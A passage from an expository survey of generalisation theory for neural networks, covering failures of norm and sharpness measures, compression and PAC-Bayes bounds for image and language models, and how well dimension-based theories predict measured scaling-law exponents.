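The spectral-norm bound ordered only about 23 per cent of pairs correctly, so reversing its predictions would have been much more accurate. Sharpness did best among these measures, with an overall score of 0.48, which corresponds to ordering about 74 per cent of pairs correctly. It measures how small a change to the weights is enough to raise the training error noticeably.

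Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object that average results hide failures, because a theory that predicts the effect of width correctly in most networks but backwards in the rest is still flawed. They evaluated 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments and looked at each measure's worst setting. Every measure had at least one setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalisation error. No measure reliably predicted the effects of width and depth, the changes that matter most for overparameterisation.

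Most of the measures predicted the effect of more training data. This fits poorly with what Nagarajan and Kolter observed, which was that norm bounds grew as the training set did, though the smallest batches they used may account for much of the difference.

Even a high correlation would not show that a measure causes good predictions. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier, where multiplying all the weights by ten after training makes the norm ten times larger without changing any classifications. In regression, the same change would multiply every prediction by ten, so the size of the weights is more directly connected to the error.

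### Why no formula can be accurate everywhere

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that some of these failures are unavoidable. They consider any formula that estimates a trained network's true error from the network and its training set. Norm and margin bounds arguably fit this description, as do many bounds based on sharpness.

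Suppose the data contain no noise and training returns a function h that fits them perfectly. In an overparameterised class, many other functions also fit the training set perfectly but differ from h elsewhere. If h is the true function, its error is zero. If one of the others is the true function, the error of h may be large. The formula uses only the training set and h, which are the same in both cases, so it gives the same value for the error, which must be wrong in at least one of them.

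The theorem uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. If the sample is no larger than half the VC dimension, every formula is wrong by at least about 12.5 percentage points for at least 49 per cent of the combinations of training algorithm and data distribution that the proof considers.

A formula may be more accurate if it also depends on the training algorithm. For an algorithm that always returns the same classifier, the training error alone is an excellent estimate of the error on new data, but such an algorithm learns nothing. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns certain families of functions well, no formula can estimate its error accurately under every distribution. One of their examples uses parity functions, which indicate whether a chosen subset of bits contains an odd number of ones. If an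 algorithm learns enough of these functions, no estimate of its error is always accurate to within 25 percentage points.

These results allow for a bound that is accurate on photographs and poor elsewhere, but explaining that accuracy would require identifying what photographs have in common. The theorems concern classification without label noise. The reasoning about two possible true functions also applies to regression, but the figures do not. A held-out test set avoids the problem because it supplies new information about the true function, but it does not explain the result.

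### Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds

The bounds that do give non-trivial numbers for large networks use the length of the trained network's description instead of the size of its class. The simplest version has a short proof. For a network fixed in advance, the probability that its true error exceeds its training error by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). Before seeing the data, choose a code that assigns a string of bits to every possible network, such that no string is the beginning of another. A network with a string of ℓ bits gets a failure probability of δ × 2^(−ℓ). For such a code the numbers 2^(−ℓ) add up to at most 1, so the total probability of any failure is at most δ. Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to δ × 2^(−ℓ) gives, for all networks at once,

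true error ≤ training error + √((ℓ log 2 + log(1/δ))/(2n)).

With 60,000 training images, a network that compresses to 3,000 bits has, with 95 per cent confidence, a true error at most 13 percentage points above its training error. This bound does not depend on how many parameters the network had before compression.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a random choice of network. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) One fixes a distribution P over networks before seeing the data and chooses another, Q, afterwards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average errors of networks drawn from Q satisfy

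true error ≤ training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ) + 2)/(2n − 1)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If small changes to the trained weights do little harm, Q can be spread widely around them. It then takes fewer bits to specify Q than to specify the exact weights.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this to calculate the first informative bounds for modern overparameterised networks. Their networks had 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters and were trained on 55,000 images to distinguish the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. After ordinary training, Dziugaite and Roy added Gaussian noise to the weights and adjusted its centre and spread to minimise the bound. The resulting error bounds were between 16 and 22 per cent. The noisy networks had test errors of about 3 per cent, and the original ones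 less than 2 per cent.

In the smallest bound, the divergence was 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits, for 471,000 weights. With random labels, it rose to about 290,000 bits, more than five times the number needed to list the labels, and the bound was vacuous. This bound therefore passes the random-label test, unlike a capacity bound.

### Bounds for image classifiers

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used ordinary compression methods to obtain an upper bound of 96.5 per cent on the error for ImageNet. Random guessing has an error of 99.9 per cent, so the bound is informative, but the paper calls its bounds "far from tight".

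Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, improved the compression by building it into the training. They started from random weights and let training change them only within a random subspace with comparatively few dimensions. They then rounded the coordinates in this subspace to a few shared values, encoded the more frequent values with fewer bits and chose the number of dimensions that gave the best bound. The table gives the resulting upper limits on the error, with 95 per cent confidence.

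| Data | Random guessing | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on other images | Part of the data used to choose the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 90% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 32.8% | 28.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 81.3% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | – | 40.9% |

The best digit network compressed to 0.38 kilobytes and the ImageNet network to 46.3 kilobytes. By the simple formula, the ImageNet network's compressed size adds about 32 percentage points to the bound. The other 60 or so must come from the compressed network's mistakes on its own training images, so the network lost most of its accuracy when it was compressed that far.

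The last column has the best-looking bounds, but they explain the least. To calculate them, researchers train a network on part of the data, centre the distribution P on that network and compute the bound on the rest. Lotfi and colleagues found that hardly any learning happened after P was set, so the bound amounts to an ordinary check on held-out data. The bounds in the pretrained column have a weaker form of the same limitation, because they cover the adaptation to the new task but not the pretraining.

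Controlled changes to the data give stronger evidence that compressed size is relevant. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns, compressed better than a fully connected network with the same number of parameters (500,000). Shuffling the pixels removed this advantage, as one would expect if it came from the local structure of images. Shuffling the labels raised the bound to 100 per cent for both networks. This last result is predictable, because specifying n random labels from ten classes takes at least n log 10/log 2 bits, which makes the complexity term at least √(log 10/2), or 1.07, at every sample size.

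Lotfi and colleagues also compared stochastic gradient descent with training on all the images at once. The best bounds on CIFAR-10 for one network were 74.7 and 75.3 per cent respectively, so the randomness of stochastic gradient descent does not seem to explain why a network is compressible.

### Bounds for language models

Language models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Earlier compression bounds counted each training document as one example, because tokens within a document depend on one another. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, use a martingale argument to count tokens instead. The argument compares the model's loss on each token with its expected loss given the text so far, and these differences average out even when the tokens are dependent. Because there are far more tokens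 than documents, the effective sample is larger and the bounds require less compression. They are non-vacuous for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, and were the first such bounds for models in practical use that write good text. They limit the expected loss on possible next tokens after the contexts in the training data, not the loss on new documents.

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Finzi and colleagues study models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the most efficient ratio of data to model size. At four bits per parameter, describing such a model takes 0.2 bits per training token at every scale. Their bound improves as models grow because the loss varies less from token to token and rounding the weights does less damage. If each token counts as an example, these models are not overparameterised, so the result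 does not explain why adding parameters helps when the amount of data is fixed.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts active features in a feature dictionary instead of counting parameters. The table gives the paper's bounds on the loss, in bits per token.

| Model | Calibration sample | Training loss | Bound | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
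| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

A model that guessed uniformly among about 29,000 tokens would have a loss of 14.84 bits. GPT-2's full vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the bound is barely non-vacuous. The count of active features is close to the size of the dictionary (24,399 out of 24,576 for GPT-2 with the larger sample), so it may reflect the researchers' choice of dictionary more than the model's complexity.

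Researchers have since extended the approach to later stages of training, including reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's answers (*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2026). But according to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), the best bounds for neural networks remain much weaker than estimates from held-out data.

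### Does compressibility remove the mystery?

Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of the researchers behind the 2022 image bounds, argues that it largely does. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), he summarises the bounds as

expected risk ≤ empirical risk + compressibility,

where a more compressible model has a smaller second term. On this view, a good general-purpose learner combines a very flexible class with a preference for functions that a short program can compute. Large networks have such a preference, and real data mostly have short descriptions too. Fitting random labels is then no paradox, because a preference for simplicity does not stop a network from using a complicated function when nothing simpler fits. This answers the objection from random labels, which works only against a fixed simple class.

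The argument still leaves a good deal unexplained.

A bound of this kind shows that a network with a given training error and compressed size will probably do well on fresh data. It holds regardless of why the compressed size is small, so it does not explain why gradient descent finds a compressible network when so many others fit the same data. Wilson attributes this to a bias in networks towards simple functions, but a theory of training would have to derive that bias. The theorems about trained networks derive it only in special cases, such as the kernel regime.

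The bounds also usually apply to a different network from the one people use. The 58.2 per cent bound for CIFAR-10 applies to a network trained in a small subspace and then rounded, while Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network had a test error of about 14 per cent with no explicit regularisation. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 paper that their bounds favour smaller models, although larger ones tend to predict better. Wilson replies that more recent bounds become tighter as models grow. Lotfi and colleagues also do not claim that a network must be compressible to predict well, so a poor bound may reflect a poor compression method.

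Compression cannot explain how regression networks that fit noisy responses exactly can still generalise. If a network stores even one random bit of noise per response, the complexity term in the bound is at least √(log 2/2) ≈ 0.59 times the largest possible loss, for any sample size n. Benign overfitting therefore needs a different explanation, such as noise being spread over many weak directions.

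For networks that don't fit the noise, compression arguments agree well with minimax theory. An optimal network for β-smooth functions has about n^(d/(2β+d)) parameters. At roughly log n bits per parameter, its description takes about n^(-2β/(2β+d)) log n bits per example, which matches the minimax rate up to the logarithm. If the compressed size of trained networks grew with n at the same rate as this description, a compression argument using the faster bound for squared loss could explain a measured rate. The image bounds in the table use only one sample size per dataset, so they limit the error at that size but don't show how fast it falls as n grows.

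## Predicted rates against measured learning curves

If f0 has smoothness β and the inputs have intrinsic dimension d_M, the minimax rate is n^(-α), where α = 2β/(2β+d_M). *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (2026) is the most recent paper to show that deep networks attain this rate up to logarithmic factors. A plot of log excess risk against log n should then approach a straight line with slope −α. Researchers call such power laws scaling laws, whether the horizontal axis shows training examples n, parameters P or computation.

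A measured slope determines only the ratio of β to d_M. An exponent of 1/2 fits both β = 1 with d_M = 2 and β = 15 with d_M = 30, and every exponent between 0 and 1 fits some pair. Testing the predicted rate therefore requires a separate measurement of the dimension and a reason for choosing β.

### Fitting an exponent

The usual formula for a learning curve is

L(n) = E + B × n^(−α),

where L(n) is the test loss and E is the irreducible error, the level at which the curve flattens out. In regression E is σ², plus the approximation error if the network's size is fixed. Language models have a different loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Here E includes the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect model.

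Many papers leave E out and fit a straight line to log L(n). The slope of that curve at n is

−α × (L(n) − E)/L(n),

so the line understates α whenever E is positive, and the error grows as the loss approaches E.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, show how much this matters. They refitted data from the Chinchilla study, in which Hoffmann and colleagues trained language models of many sizes in 2022, and obtained

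L = 1.817 + 478/P^0.347 + 2144/n^0.367.

For a very large model, this gives a loss of 2.27 at ten billion tokens and 1.90 at a trillion. A straight line through those two points on a log-log plot has a slope of only −0.039, about a tenth of the true exponent. For six models from another family, Pythia, leaving out E changed the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two and increased the fit's squared error almost tenfold.

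Including E makes α hard to estimate, because few points lie near the flat end of the curve and a slightly larger E can compensate for a larger α. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted each model size in the Chinchilla data separately, most of the data exponents fell between 0.3 and 0.6.

### Exponents from the dimension of the data

Simulated data without noise avoid the problem, because E is then zero. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) used such data to test a simple theory of how error depends on the number of parameters when training data are unlimited. Suppose a network with P parameters divides a d_M-dimensional manifold into about P cells and fits a linear function in each. The squared error is then of order P^(−4/d_M), the approximation error for β = 2. The exponent should be at least 4/d_M, with equality for a target with no special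 structure.

In their main test, "student" networks of many sizes learned to reproduce the responses of a "teacher" network with fixed random weights. Between 2 and 19 of the teacher's inputs varied, and every batch of training data was new. Sharma and Kaplan estimated d_M from distances between neighbouring activation vectors in the students' last hidden layer. The estimates agreed closely with 4/α. The number of varying inputs was usually a little higher than the estimates and agreed less well with 4/α. When the loss was the p-th power of the error instead of its square, the exponent changed to about 2p/d_M, as the theory predicts.

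The theory was much less accurate for language. Kaplan and colleagues had already reported an exponent of 0.076 for GPT-type models, from a fit without an irreducible term. This gives 4/α ≈ 53, while Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of at least 90 in GPT-2. The inequality holds, but the exponent is well above 4/d_M. The tokens of a single passage gave a dimension of only about 7, which suggests that no single dimension describes text at every scale.

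Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the theory to the number of training examples and distinguished two regimes:

- In the resolution-limited regime, the model is effectively unlimited in size and more data let it resolve finer detail. The nearest training input is about n^(−1/d_M) away, which suggests a loss of order n^(−4/d_M) for a piecewise linear fit. Their theorem guarantees only n^(−1/d_M).
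- In the variance-limited regime, the model's size is fixed and n is much larger than P. The loss approaches its limit at the rate 1/n, whatever the data or architecture, because random variation between training sets has a variance of order 1/n.

The two regimes also exist with data and model size exchanged. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) stresses that they occur together, with the data-dependent exponent for whichever quantity is the bottleneck and exponent 1 for the other.

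The classical error bound P^(−4/d_M) + P/n contains both effects. At a fixed P, the bound falls like 1/n towards a plateau. The minimax exponent 4/(4+d_M) appears only if the experimenter increases P with n to balance the two terms. A curve measured with one network size therefore does not test the minimax exponent, even if every assumption about the data holds. The exponent 4/d_M in the resolution-limited regime also assumes noiseless responses, since a network that interpolates noisy ones need not approach f0. The noiseless and noisy exponents are 1 and 0.5 when d_M = 4, but 0.133 and 0.118 when d_M = 30, a difference few experiments could detect.

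In the experiments of Bahri and colleagues, the variance-limited exponents were close to 1 across several datasets, architectures and losses. The resolution-limited exponents followed 4/d_M for teacher and student networks, but the relation was "less clear" for real images. Merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10 changed it strongly. Both results are consistent with the exponent depending on the geometry of the inputs.

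### How well can anyone measure the dimension?

The most widely cited dimensions for image collections come from Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. Their estimator uses the fact that the number of neighbours within a radius r of a point grows like r^d_M. If T_j is the distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour, then

1/d_M ≈ average of log(T_k/T_j) over j = 1, …, k − 1.

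They average this over all images and invert the result.

| Image set | Estimate with k = 3 | Estimate with k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 7 | 13 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 26 |
| CelebA faces | 9 | 26 |
| MS-COCO | 22 | 36 |
| ImageNet | 26 | 43 |

These figures are far smaller than the 150,528 pixel values in an ImageNet picture, but they depend heavily on k. A larger k makes the estimate less variable but biases it upwards. For ImageNet with β = 2, halving the error would take 180 times as much data if the dimension is 26, and 3,400 times as much if it is 43.

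In high dimensions the estimator is biased in the other direction, giving values that are too low. Pope and colleagues tested it on pictures of dogs made by a generator network, whose number of free random inputs is an upper limit on the pictures' dimension. With 16 free inputs, the estimates ranged from 10.5 to 19.2. The estimates with 64 inputs were nearly the same as those with 128, between 20 and about 32. The generator may not use all its inputs fully, but 10,000 pictures are also far too few to fill a space of 128 dimensions, so neighbouring pictures are too far apart to reveal its local shape. The true dimension of ImageNet could therefore be well above 43.

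Estimates from other methods differ even more. For CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues obtained a dimension of 7 from distances along a graph of neighbours, 11 from the two nearest neighbours, 21 from their own method with k = 5, and 96 from a variant that corrects for curvature. With β = 2, halving the error would take 7 times as much data if the dimension were 7, and 34 million times as much if it were 96. Pope and colleagues prefer their own method because the others did badly on the artificial pictures.

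A dimension estimator can return a plausible number even when there is no dimension to estimate. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) reports this for networks that learn modular addition (clock arithmetic), whose internal representations do not form a manifold.

Pope and colleagues ran controlled experiments that depend less on the estimator. They trained classifiers on artificial pictures and varied the number of free inputs directly. With more free inputs, the network needed more examples to reach the same test error, whereas enlarging the pictures without adding detail made almost no difference. This is good evidence that intrinsic dimension affects learning, though it does not confirm the formula for the exponent.

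### Transformers on a manifold

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks in which each position in a sequence can use information from other positions. In *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, Havrilla and Liao (2024) prove that an exact empirical risk minimiser over a suitable class of transformers has an excess risk of order n^(−2β/(2β+d_M)), up to logarithmic factors, when the inputs lie on a manifold of dimension d_M. The theorem assumes smoothness β ≤ 1 and noiseless responses.

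To compare this with practice, they trained 125-million-parameter language models on three datasets: web text, database code and TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by AI. They estimated d_M from the final-layer vectors of a trained model, using 20 neighbours and the same kind of estimator as Pope and colleagues, and assumed β = 1. The measured exponents were between 0.10 and 0.15, and the predictions were within 0.02 of them.

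That margin makes a large difference to the amount of data needed. Halving the loss takes about 1,000 times as much data at an exponent of 0.10, 320 times as much at 0.12, and 140 times as much at 0.14.

The choice of β matters more. With a dimension of 15.6, one of Havrilla and Liao's estimates for web text, the predicted exponent is 0.11 for β = 1, but 0.06 for β = 1/2 and 0.20 for β = 2. They acknowledge that β = 1 is a simplifying assumption. They also measured the exponents by fitting straight lines to the total loss, whereas the theorem concerns the excess over the irreducible error. For a two-layer transformer trained on web text, Barkeshli and colleagues obtained a data exponent of about 0.51 when they included the irreducible term. If exponents of that size are typical, the close match at 0.10 to 0.15 is partly an artefact of fitting the total loss.

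Language also fits the theorem's conditions poorly. The next token is not a noiseless function of the text before it, and Barkeshli and colleagues object that sequences of discrete tokens have "no obvious data manifold". If the responses were noiseless, the theorem's rate would not be the best possible, because copying the response of the nearest training input would achieve the faster rate n^(−2/d_M) for Lipschitz functions in more than two dimensions.

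Havrilla and Liao include one check that doesn't require estimating the dimension d_M. Their theory gives a model-size exponent of 2/d_M and a data exponent of 2/(2+d_M), so either exponent can be calculated from the other. Chinchilla's model-size exponent of 0.34 gives a predicted data exponent of 0.25, compared with a reported 0.28. For the older GPT models, the predicted data exponent is 0.070, compared with a reported 0.095.

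### Spectra, hierarchies and the statistics of text

*Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) explains scaling laws in general with a formula equivalent to the kernel gradient descent rate, n^(−2r/(2r+γ)). The exponent depends on the kernel's eigenvalues and the target. In the random-feature models of Bahri and colleagues, eigenvalues that fall like i^(−1−a) give a loss of order n^(−a).

The spectral account overlaps with the dimension-based one, because the eigenvalues of a kernel with t derivatives on a d_M-dimensional manifold must fall at least as fast as i^(−1−t/d_M). The spectral account's weakness is that it assumes fixed features. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that exponents can change when a network learns features or someone preprocesses the data differently, so they are not properties of the data alone.

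Hierarchical models of data assume that sentences and images consist of parts within parts. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, generate sequences from a tree. Each level has v possible symbols, and each symbol produces s symbols at the next level according to one of m rules. A network learns a rule once the sample is large enough to reveal the correlations that the rule causes.

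When the task is to predict the last token, learning each further level of the tree takes about m² times as much data and multiplies the remaining loss by m/v^(s−1). With v = 32, s = 2 and m = 8, 64 times as much data reduces the loss to a quarter, which gives an exponent of 1/3. If some rules are more common than others, as some words are, the details of this curve change but its exponent does not. In classification, the rule frequencies do determine the exponent. If the k-th most common rule has a frequency proportional to k^(−1−a), the error eventually falls like n^(−a/(1+a)), and the hierarchy only determines how much data the network needs before that decline begins.

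Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, apply similar reasoning to real text. Two measured quantities enter the prediction:

- The correlation between tokens t positions apart falls like t^(−c).
- The entropy of the next token, given the previous t tokens, approaches its limit like t^(−h).

With n training tokens, sampling noise in an estimated correlation is of order n^(−1/2). A correlation is detectable only if it exceeds this noise, so the model can use tokens up to about n^(1/(2c)) positions back. Substituting this distance for t in the entropy gives an excess loss of order

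n^(−h/(2c)).

The argument assumes that the model learns to use the text within this distance faster than the distance grows. This assumption is expected to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks, but it was confirmed for short contexts in a trained transformer.

| Text | h | c | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponent, 95 per cent intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.172 to 0.198 | 0.177 to 0.195 (first 5 points), 0.149 to 0.175 (first 12) |
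| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.116 to 0.166 | 0.132 to 0.155 (first 5 points), 0.147 to 0.161 (first 8) |

The theory also predicts the learning curve for each context length. After rescaling, these curves nearly coincided, which is a stronger test than matching one slope.

The inputs required some judgement. The central value of h for WikiText comes from three points. WikiText's correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that, and the theory uses the first. The fitted exponents come from straight lines without an irreducible term. On TinyStories they fall as the fit includes more points, as they would if the loss were approaching a floor. Cagnetta and colleagues expect a departure at large n for another reason, the models' limited context length. Their models made effective use of only a few tens of tokens of context, so the theory remains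 untested at the scale of commercial models.

Results from Barkeshli and colleagues are harder to reconcile with any theory that derives the exponent from power laws in the data. They trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a random graph with about 8,000 nodes. Neither the graph nor the walks contain a power law, yet the loss closely followed one, with a data exponent of 0.75, whereas counting transitions would give an exponent of 1.

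They then trained on artificial text in which each token depends only on the previous one. Longer contexts don't help predict such text, so the mechanism of Cagnetta and colleagues cannot operate, but the data exponent was still 0.55, close to the 0.51 for real text. The exponent for model size did differ, at about 1 for the artificial text and between 0.35 and 0.5 for real text. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) advances the theory of that exponent by deriving curves for model width from word frequencies. These curves closely match results on two text collections.

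### Predicted beforehand or fitted afterwards

A theory predicts an exponent only if its inputs are obtained independently of the learning curve. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) instead infers a dimension for language from published learning curves. It divides 2 by their model-size exponents, which gives 26.3 from the results of Kaplan and colleagues and about 5.7 from Chinchilla. It attributes the difference to insufficient training of Kaplan's larger models, though the lack of an irreducible-loss term in Kaplan's fit probably contributes too.

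| Comparison | Source of the theory's inputs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bahri and colleagues, exponent of 1 | None needed | Predicted |
| Sharma and Kaplan, teacher and student | Dimension from the students' activations | Predicted |
| Sharma and Kaplan, GPT-2 | Dimension from activations; exponent already published | Tested afterwards, no close match |
| Havrilla and Liao | Dimension from a trained model; β assumed | Partly predicted |
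| Cagnetta and colleagues | Correlations counted in the text; entropies from trained models | Predicted, with some choice of fitting range |
| *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* | The measured exponent itself | Fitted afterwards |

The predictions were published together with the measurements they matched, so readers cannot see which alternatives the researchers tried first. Two of the theories use TinyStories, which allows a rare comparison. Havrilla and Liao measured an exponent below 0.15, while Cagnetta and colleagues measured values mostly above that, and each group's theory fits its own measurement. Applying both theories to the same curves, with the irreducible term included, would be a much better test.

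### One task is not a worst case

A minimax rate describes the error on the hardest functions at each sample size n, and those functions change with n, whereas a learning curve tracks the error on one fixed target. If the error falls faster than the minimax rate, the target is easier than the worst case. If it falls more slowly over the measured range, the theorem may still hold with a large constant. Agreement between the predicted and measured exponents is therefore weaker support for the theory than it appears.

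Sharma and Kaplan trained student networks on the summed outputs of three teacher networks, each with its own three inputs. The data had about nine dimensions, for which the general formula gives an exponent of 4/9. The measured exponent was close to 4/3, the value for three dimensions, as one would expect if the students learned the three parts separately. Theories of composition predict this kind of gain, but a prediction based on the dimension alone would have been too low by a factor of three.

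Their ordinary teachers are not worst cases either. Each had about 373,000 weights, so a student of the same shape could copy it exactly, with no error. The exponent 4/d_M can therefore describe only students that are too small, or not trained well enough, to copy the teacher exactly.

Čadež and Kim (2025), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression*, trained networks to estimate the physical parameters of magnetic materials and found scaling exponents between 1 and 2 for both data and model size. Minimax rates for noisy regression are never faster than 1/n, so the responses in this task were presumably almost free of noise.

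### Are large language models overparameterised?

The refitted Chinchilla formula implies a best balance between data and model size for a given amount of computation. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the balance is about 1.25 trillion tokens, or 18 per parameter. Developers often train on far more data than this, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. The table gives developers' published figures for some openly available models.

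| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 |
| Qwen3 235B (2025) | 235 billion | 36 trillion | 150 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 15 |

The last three models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion, and counting only those raises its ratio to about 480. Companies rarely publish these numbers for their strongest closed models, so the ratio at the frontier in late 2026 is unknown.

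If each token counts as one training example, none of these models is overparameterised. A more basic difference is that they see most of their training text only once. During the first pass, a model predicts each token before training on it, so its loss on new training text estimates its test loss. It does not train on the same examples enough times to fit their noise.

In single-pass training, more data also means more training steps, so the learning curve combines statistical and optimisation error. This may be why Barkeshli and colleagues found data exponents of 0.5 to 0.75 for models of fixed size, whereas the variance-limited argument implies that the exponent should eventually be 1.

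The theory of overparameterised networks may become more relevant to language models if developers run short of new text. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes a shift from training limited by computation to training limited by data, and calls for theory that covers repeated passes over the same examples. Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments were already limited by data, since WikiText has only about 100 million words and their largest models for it had 600 million parameters.
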